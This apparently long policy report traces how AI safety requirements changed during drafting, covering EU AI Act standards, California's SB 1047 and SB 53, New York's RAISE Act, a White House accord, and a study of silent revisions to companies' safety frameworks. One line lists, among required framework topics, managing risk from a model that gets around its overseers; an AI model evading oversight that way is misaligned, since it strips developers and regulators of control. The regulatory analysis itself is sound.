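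Drafters who expect objections may also start with a stricter text than they hope to keep. Wagner and colleagues considered whether the EPA did this but could not see its earliest drafts. They doubted it, because courts judge each objection separately and give an agency no credit for having compromised with industry. They also noted that environmental groups had won five of the six cases courts decided on these rules, which suggests that at least some final rules were too lax.

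Drafters can also soften a text before anyone sees it. The Disruptive Competition Project warned that companies would have to be willing to sign the Code, which any drafter would already have known. If the chairs left out a measure because they expected companies to refuse to sign, the companies would have influenced the text, but there would be no trace of this in the drafts or in anyone's requests for changes.

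Influence at this early stage can be very direct. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official, whom Cary Coglianese had interviewed, who spent about nine months writing a complete regulation with supporting data. The official gave the 300-page document to the EPA before the agency had started its own process, and said it had "a tremendous impact".

### Evidence that would show more

Meeting records are a good start because they show who had access to officials. According to Pierce, agency officials held 450 meetings with outsiders before they proposed the Volcker rule, which restricts speculative trading by banks, and 93.1% of these were with financial institutions or their representatives. Since 1993 the White House has also had to log its meetings with outside groups about rules under review. To connect a meeting with a change, a researcher also needs the text of the rule from just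 before and just after the meeting.

Written reasons help most when they identify both the argument and the words it changed. The drafters of the Code did this in March when they explained why they had returned to the phrase "loss of control". Even a specific reason may leave out a political one, since officials choose explanations they can defend in public.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps. Yackee describes a study of rulemaking in one American state that combined government records, a survey of interest groups and interviews with the officials who wrote the rules. The groups that had the resources for both formal comments and private conversations seemed to have the most success. But a lobbyist may exaggerate the effect of their work, and an official may not want to admit who supplied a paragraph, so their accounts are most convincing when dated documents support them.

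For the Code, such documents would be most valuable for the period between March and July 2025, when the drafters made changes such as dropping the unacceptable risk tier without publishing an intermediate draft or explanatory notes. Nemitz and Oueslati's accusation of privileged access concerns the same months. If the AI Office released the dated working versions and a list of its meetings with companies, outsiders could at least check whether each change came before or after the companies asked for it.

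## 2023 to 2026: writing European standards for the AI Act

The Code of Practice covers general-purpose models. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or watches students for cheating during exams, the AI Act relies on harmonised standards. The Commission requests these European technical standards and, if it approves them, cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A system or company that meets a cited standard is then legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. By late October 2026, the Commission had cited only one of these standards, and legislators had postponed the high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months.

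### From "appropriate" accuracy to a test

Under the Act, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its remaining risk must be "acceptable". A tester cannot tell from either word what to measure. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to supply the detail, then replaced the request after legislators had finished the Act. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria".

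The request defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform its task, as distinct from "statistical accuracy", the share of answers that are correct. If one student in 100 cheats, a monitoring system that never flags anyone is correct for 99% of students but useless. The standards must therefore make providers choose suitable metrics, declare the level their system reaches and measure it reliably. The committee can define levels for particular kinds of system "where justified", but otherwise the provider sets the level.

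A clause can still be checkable if the provider picks the number, although a test can't show whether that number is "appropriate". Suppose a standard required providers of exam software to declare the highest rate at which it falsely accuses honest students, and to support that figure with a test. A provider that declared 1% would have to test the software on 299 honest students without a false accusation to be 95% confident of its claim (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). If the clause set no sample size, the provider could test only 50, and software that falsely accuses 5% of honest students would have about an 8% chance of accusing none of them (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08).

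In its request, the Commission also defined "state of the art" as consolidated and accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. In the final Code of Practice, the phrase means the forefront of the field, beyond best practice. A test method could therefore be state of the art for exam software but not for a general-purpose model.

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, has been writing the standards since 2021. When a draft is ready, the national standards bodies open it to public comment in an enquiry and later hold a formal vote on the revised text. The European Commission then assesses it. Outside consultants often help with this step, but the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its own staff would assess the AI standards using the consultants' checklist. Under the checklist, a standard should leave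 no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

Seven Commission officials also follow the committee's work as non-voting observers, and five of them come from a unit that will help with the assessment. They can warn the committee early about a clause that the Commission would reject. The drawback is that some of them may later assess texts they advised on.

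### A standard for companies before one for products

EN 18286, the first standard finished, mostly concerns the company. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, meaning a provider's procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI systems. The October 2025 enquiry draft, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on resources and competence, which the checklist discourages. But the committee could hardly avoid them, because Article 17 is itself a duty on companies. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes the result as "practical processes which can be verified".

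The committee made some definitions tighter than those in international standards. ISO's general definition of a requirement includes needs that are "generally implied", but the draft covers only those that are "stated and obligatory". In the draft, "quality" means fulfilling the regulatory requirements, whereas in ISO 9001, the best-known quality management standard, it also includes customers' expectations. These changes give an auditor less to argue about, but they also make quality depend on the Act's own wording, which includes loose terms such as "appropriate" accuracy.

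The draft leaves providers to choose how they meet the Act's product requirements. They can use harmonised standards, specifications written by the Commission, other standards or their own technical solutions. In one of the draft's examples, a maker of fall detectors relies on a method it developed itself after a risk assessment. If two providers of exam software had equally thorough procedures, but one product falsely accused 1% of honest students and the other 8%, an auditor could find that both providers have a sound quality management system. The auditor would need another standard to decide whether either product is accurate enough.

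EN 18286 gives companies a clearer way to comply with Article 17 of the AI Act, but following it creates no presumption that their products are accurate or safe. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says, "This standard changes everything".

The scope of EN 18286 changed between the enquiry draft and the final text. The draft covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The final text omits "improvement" and adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that provide high-risk systems. The omission may be only editorial, or the committee may have relaxed clause 4.1 of the draft, which required providers to "continually improve" their systems. An outsider would have to compare the full texts to find out.

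### Acceptable risk

The risk management standard, prEN 18228, matters more for thresholds. It was still a working draft when the quality management draft went to enquiry, but CEN had borrowed several of its definitions for that draft. Risk is defined as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and harm includes interference with fundamental rights. According to a note, severity need not be a number. For harm to rights, severity depends on factors such as how many people are affected, whether the harm can be undone and whether the victims are children.

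Another definition in the draft, taken from an older ISO/IEC guide, describes risk control as keeping risks within "specified levels", but doesn't specify the levels or who sets them. The borrowed notes also list ways to verify that a provider has dealt with risks to rights: consulting people who might be affected, testing in real conditions, or asking independent experts for a review. The draft introduces this list with "can include", so the notes alone don't oblige a provider to do any of them.

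Engineers have long estimated how often machines will injure people, but they have less experience estimating how often software will violate rights. The Commission's Joint Research Centre found that no other EU product law of this type requires standards to cover fundamental rights, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). A single number for acceptable risk would have to cover both a power grid failure and the unfair rejection of a job applicant, so the committee is unlikely to set one.

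A standard could set different numerical limits for different uses. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), which argues for context-sensitive standards on robustness, reports that the Joint Research Centre prefers a few requirements that apply to all sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. This approach keeps the standards short and consistent but makes numerical limits harder to include. NIST had the same difficulty with a framework meant for everyone.

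In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards against the checklist. The European Commission reported that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. In its summary, the Commission didn't identify the clauses or specify whether they were too detailed or too vague, so outsiders can't tell how the committee responded.

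### Why the international standards were not enough

The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard published in 2023, was unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. The committee therefore could not save time by adopting it. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation normally judges against its own goals, whereas the AI Act defines risk in terms of harm. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants but the employer still fills its vacancies and nobody sues, the employer may see little risk to its business, but the harm to the applicants still counts under the Act.

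The Commission's request allowed CEN and CENELEC to use ISO and IEC texts only if these were compatible with the Act's definitions and purpose. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that the committee had by then declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, one of them on risk. The draft standard on logging is still a joint text with ISO and IEC, and the quality management draft has annexes that match its clauses to those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Insisting on the Act's concept of risk protected the public better, but it also meant writing more of the text from scratch.

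### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "dominated by a few large companies". The European Commission replied that it had no official statistics on the committee's membership. The list of members shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. In March 2025 the committee's own inclusiveness group sent out a questionnaire. The results indicated that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

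This figure weakens the complaint but doesn't refute it. The figure depends on who replied and who counts as independent, since a self-employed consultant may have corporate clients. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay an engineer to work on one standard full-time, while ETUC receives about €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work. National bodies cast the formal votes, so neither side's count of experts predicts the outcome of a vote.

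Groups outside big business hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards. ETUC has led the inclusiveness group since it began, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how the systems work, and that companies are the main users of the standards. The Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such rules would exclude anyone working for a provider of AI systems.

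That is a good reason not to ban company engineers, but it doesn't justify hiding who employs them. The Observatory had also asked for disclosure, and a committee can publish its members' employers without excluding anybody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

### What outsiders can read

CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are confidential. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing who said what without consent, unless the official minutes record it.

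The public enquiry is the main exception, because anyone can comment on a draft through a national standards body. DIN, the German body, listed the 55-page quality management draft at €143.40 in *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A free sample online contains the definitions but ends in clause 4, before the clauses on addressing risks and on verification and validation.

In a 2024 case brought by two transparency groups, the Court of Justice held that the public interest required disclosure of harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The European Commission argues that this applies only once it has cited a standard, and that releasing drafts and minutes before then would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. This is a plausible reading of the judgment, but it gives the public a right to the text only after drafting has ended.

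NIST published the comments on its framework, and the drafters of the Code explained many of their changes. Without similar records from JTC 21, nobody outside the process can tell whether a test was weakened or a threshold deleted from one working draft to the next.

### Two missed deadlines and a new law

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report "significant delays" |
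| June 2025 | With the first deadline missed, the Commission sets a new one of 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | With the second deadline missed, CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and open the enquiry on quality management |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286, and the Digital Omnibus enters into force |
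| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and exams |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | New start of the duties for those uses |
| 2 August 2028 | New start of the duties for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

The second deadline was less than ten weeks after the new request, which was never realistic for unfinished standards. Under the emergency measures, CEN and CENELEC can skip the second national vote and publish a draft directly after a positive enquiry vote, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote, which closed in June 2026.

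*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's official text of the Digital Omnibus, attributes the postponement partly to the late standards, delays in setting up national authorities, and the lack of "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission can write itself under Article 41 of the Act. But the Commission had told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to write any, because it valued the expertise and consensus behind the committee's work. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, although the immediate problem was that they were late.

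The start dates changed during the negotiations. Under the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the duties would have begun 6 or 12 months after the Commission decided that enough standards or other support was available, and no later than the two dates that are now law. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates. The duties can no longer start early, but companies know when they will apply. Fixed dates also prevent the people writing the standards, some of whom work for companies that will have to follow them, from affecting the start date by working faster or slower.

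### Is delay a form of dilution?

A duty that has not started demands nothing, so the Digital Omnibus diluted the high-risk requirements for at least 16 months for uses such as hiring, and 12 months for regulated products. Some of the effect will last much longer. Under the Act's grace period, as the European Parliament and Council clarified it, a provider that sells the first unit of a model before the start date can go on selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting the accuracy requirement. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply eventually in any case.)

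The Digital Omnibus also reduced some duties permanently. It lets more small and medium-sized companies comply with parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way. It moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

Supporters of the postponement argued that applying the duties on time would have been worse. The European Parliament, which approved the postponement by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, said it would prevent legal uncertainty. Without standards, a small company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and authorities in different countries might have given different answers. The company might then have had to redo the work when the standards arrived.

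Rushing the standards could also have done more harm than a short delay, because a bad standard could remain in use for a decade. Once the Commission cites a weak standard, companies that follow it benefit from the presumption of conformity, and an authority that finds a product too inaccurate has a harder case to make. Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then withdraw it, but that takes time too.

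This supports waiting for good standards more strongly than it supports suspending every duty in the meantime. According to the CEN draft, the Act's essential requirements are written to support assessment "even in the absence of harmonized standards". Some barely need a standard. For example, the Act already lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, and the Commission never requested a separate standard for it. Legislators could have let that duty start in August 2026 and postponed the duties that depend on new test methods.

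Critics who want a lighter law were also unhappy. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus only delayed the problem.

The extra time may not be enough. All the requested standards except EN 18286 were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, and the Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to order further standards that combine the AI Act with other product laws. The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to Lumenova AI (2025), and the standard's citation took effect 349 days later, on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). At the same pace, a standard whose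 enquiry opens after 18 December 2026 will arrive too late for the first new start date, unless the committee skips the second vote.

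## 2024 to 2026: frontier AI bills in California and New York, and the federal accord

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so states have written the first binding American rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The California and New York legislatures each passed a bill that barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but neither ban took effect. Both states' current laws instead require the largest developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them.

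### SB 1047: from a safety determination to reasonable care

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Senators had amended it three times by the version of 16 April (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024), and the dates in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* show at least nine amendments in total.

The February text covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (ten times the EU's threshold) and models of similar ability. Its central concept was the "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone kill many people with a biological weapon, or do at least $500 million of damage in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer that could rule this out was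 exempt from most of the other duties, but had to certify its reasons to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury.

The determination relied heavily on prediction, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Legislators renamed it a "limited duty exemption" in the spring and later dropped it. The final bill therefore gave every covered model the same duties, which was stricter in one respect.

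They also narrowed the scope by adding a cost condition, under which training had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. This protected small companies and universities, but it made coverage depend on the price of computing. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

The bill applies to the training run at $2 an hour, when it costs about $139 million, but wouldn't apply if the price were $1.40 an hour and the same run cost $97 million, even though the model would be exactly as capable.

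The best-known changes came in August 2024. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains them on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, as a response to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. The main ones were:

- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of it.
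- A signed statement of compliance replaced the certification under penalty of perjury.
- The bill no longer created the Frontier Model Division.
- The attorney general could seek civil penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" probably weakened the duty but made it somewhat easier for a court to apply. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and a developer that behaved sensibly has met it even if its model turns out to be dangerous. Judges and juries have applied this standard for centuries, whereas nobody knew how much evidence would amount to reasonable assurance. Two engineers could still disagree about whether a developer had taken enough care.

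The limit on penalties more clearly weakened the bill. Anthropic had asked for something like it in July, arguing that the state should deter bad outcomes instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred. After August, the attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to stop a violation, but a company that skipped its safety tests could be fined only if something went wrong or a threat was imminent.

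The final bill kept the duty to be able to shut a model down but narrowed it. The February definition of a full shutdown included all copies and derivatives. This alarmed people who release models for anyone to download, because they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The final definition covered only models and derivatives that the developer controls.

Some edits strengthened the bill. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) adds to the February version an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2026. It requires developers to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also requires them to write their safety protocols objectively and specifically enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer has followed them.

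### The veto

The Senate had approved an earlier version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the final text on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. Supporters thought the danger was too serious to leave to voluntary promises. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warn of risks up to human extinction. Wiener argued that the bill mostly required large companies to do the testing they had already promised.

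OpenAI opposed the bill, saying that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government and that a state law could drive companies out of California. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would harm open-source development and academic research. After the August changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Foley & Lardner (2024) note that his concerns were about which models it covered. In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. These are reasonable criticisms of a compute threshold, but the law he signed a year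 later uses the same figure of 10²⁶.

### SB 53 and the audit that disappeared

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in January 2025 as a much smaller proposal to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July he added requirements for large developers to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents and, from 2030, undergo annual independent audits.

The Assembly rewrote the bill on 5 September. According to the analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), these amendments created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as the law is now called. They removed the audit requirement and limited most of the duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Senate accepted the changes by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

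The law firm Steptoe says the result is narrower than the initial proposals and reflects the work of the governor's expert group on frontier AI. But that group's June 2025 report recommended third-party risk assessment as well as transparency, so it doesn't explain why legislators removed the audits. They may have wanted a bill that Newsom would sign.

The audit would have been useful even though it was more than four years away. Outsiders can't tell from a company's published safety rules whether its engineers followed them. Without an auditor, the state depends on the company's own statements, whistleblowers and whatever the attorney general can obtain in an investigation.

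### What the framework has to contain

The signed text, in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters, including:

- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
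- reducing risk based on the results, and reviewing those results before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around its overseers

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These figures determine which dangers the law covers, but not how likely such an incident has to be before a developer must hold a model back.

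When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third parties took part. A company can comply by reporting that none did. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

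The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for a good justification and does not prevent a company from lowering its own requirements. Some companies have since lowered theirs. As under the EU's Code, a company could raise its limit after a bad test result, but under this law it could release the model weeks before explaining the change. The public would at least learn of the change and could compare the old and new versions.

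How much an outsider can check under SB 53 depends heavily on what the company chooses to write in its framework. If the framework promises five attempts per task on a test of dangerous skills and no release above a score of 20%, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of those terms. A promise to "consider evaluation results as appropriate" is almost impossible to break. SB 1047 would have required objective and specific protocols, but SB 53 has no such clause.

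### New York's bar on release

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill about whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that it would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Developers would have needed a written safety protocol and test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. They would also have been barred from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

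Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The Senate passed the amendments 58 to 1 in January 2026, as PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* shows, and Hochul signed them on 27 March.

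New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's law closely. It replaces the bar on release with a framework that the developer writes itself, and the cost condition with California's revenue test of $500 million. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final law also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

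New York kept a few provisions that are stricter than California's. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. They will also fund a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that this office can write rules. The office might use that power to specify more precisely what a framework or report must contain, which could make the requirements easier to check without another vote in the legislature. As of December 2026, the act is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

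| | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | SB 53 (in effect since January 2026) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended (in effect from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
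| Evaluation duty | Before release, assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and keep repeatable test records | Assess risks as the company's own framework describes, and publish a summary | Test as the company's protocol describes, and keep repeatable test records | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Risk threshold | No release at an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | The company sets its own | No release at an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | The company sets its own |
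| External check | Annual independent audit | Company reports how far third parties took part | Company sends its protocol to state authorities | As in SB 53, with a state oversight office |
| Consequence | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for later violations, but only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need for harm | Up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

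### Did disclosure replace the safety duties?

This history can be read as a shift from duties to make models safe to duties to publish documents. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 1047 a "stricter version" of SB 53, and the table supports this. Both states dropped the bar on release, and each company now decides how much risk is too much, as under the EU's Code of Practice. The penalties also fell. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train could have reached $10 million. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that most of SB 53 covers.

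The other reading is that disclosure was the only part precise enough to enforce. Hochul's memo supports this reading. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market think tank AEI that also covers a similar law in Illinois, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 after its more guarded letter on SB 1047. This reading has some merit, because "unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold, whereas an official can establish in a few minutes whether a company has published a framework.

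But vagueness explains only some of what legislators removed. An annual audit is easy to verify, because the company either hired an auditor or did not. Repeatable test records are also easy to verify, and the ability to shut a model down takes only a little more work to check. These were among the most checkable requirements in SB 1047, and SB 53 has none of them. Legislators could have dropped the bar on release for being too vague and kept the audit. Courts could also have clarified the bar over time, but they usually interpret such standards after someone has been hurt, and waiting for that is a poor option when the harm is a catastrophe.

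SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks as well as publish them. The attorney general can fine a company that breaks its framework even if no one has been harmed, which the final version of SB 1047 did not allow. SB 53 may be the easier of the two to enforce when a company's framework is specific, but it requires little beyond publication when the framework is vague.

The first reading fits the drafting history better. The second is a good argument against one clause, the bar on unreasonable risk, but it doesn't account for the rest. (Compared with having no law at all, which was the position in both states until late 2025, the requirements became stricter.)

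### The White House accord

At the federal level, companies have made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

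Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. An internal team will make sure these controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether they do, and an independent committee of the board will oversee the arrangement.

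The third layer covers requirements that California and New York had dropped, but only as a promise. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A company could set its controls to respond only to a very high level of danger, and the auditor could still truthfully report that they work.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies agreed on several with the administration's task force. By 31 December, they will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they will have "minimum internal standards" for the controls in place and "will aim" to have the board committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says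 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

If a company names its auditor, anyone will be able to check whether it has met the December deadline. The January deadline is harder to check, because the word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, and the commitment does not require it to publish them. Apparently no draft of the standards was public in early December, so there was no text to comment on or compare with a final version.

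### Federal bills that would override the states

Congress can pre-empt state laws, or override them with a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but the idea returned in two drafts in 2026.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first federal draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and that a safety group complained it does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The 269-page draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and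 unions and consumer groups objected to suspending state laws.

Senate negotiators were working on the second draft in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Either draft could suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act through pre-emption. But the House draft would also restore mandatory audits at the federal level, and the Senate draft would restore a power to stop a release, both of which the states had removed. Whether this exchange would strengthen the safety requirements depends on wording that could change several more times, such as what the auditors would examine and what finding would justify blocking a model. Later amendments could also weaken the federal duties while leaving the pre-emption in place.

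Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. After the Democrats' gains in the November elections, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue, but that the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

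## August 2025 to December 2026: what happened to the requirements once the texts were final

The Code of Practice and California's SB 53 have both been final since 2025, but they let each company set its limits on dangerous capabilities in a safety framework that it can rewrite. Since August 2025, these limits have therefore changed mostly when companies revised their frameworks, and companies don't have to publish drafts of those revisions first.

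Anthropic has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. On 8 July 2026 it revised the policy's threshold for AI that automates AI research, and on 24 July it changed the risk tier in the compliance framework to align with the policy. The legal texts stayed the same, but anyone checking whether Anthropic follows its framework now has to apply the new tier. The Code requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed, and California requires a public justification, but neither requires anyone's approval.

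A changelog can meet this duty while giving readers little information. In March 2026 Anthropic recorded that it had revised its tiers for all four categories of systemic risk to fit its "evolving threat models and capability assessments", but it didn't say whether any tier became stricter. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from its portal, so the public can't compare them.

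### How much companies disclose about their revisions

Zhu's study measures how common such gaps are. It covers 43 versions of the frameworks of 12 developers, all of which published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Only seven of the developers had revisions to trace. For these, Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and followed 710 commitments across them. A change was material if it altered at least one element of a commitment, such as its scope, threshold or consequence. Zhu then looked for each material change in the company's own changelog, announcement or other account of the revision, and sorted the changes into three groups:

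- announced: a reader of the account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction
- partly announced: the company mentioned the commitment or its general area, but not what happened to it
- silent: the company published an account that did not mention the change

The "silent revision rate" has two versions:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

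OpenAI made 42 material changes when it replaced the first version of its framework in April 2025. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. The unannounced share is 24% (10 of 42) at the lenient rate and 57% (24 of 42) at the strict rate, which also counts the partly announced changes.

Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account, and the other four are all from xAI, which published none. Companies made 392 material changes across those eight pairs, and the rate was 64% on the strict count and 30% on the lenient one. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers the rates to 49% and 20%.

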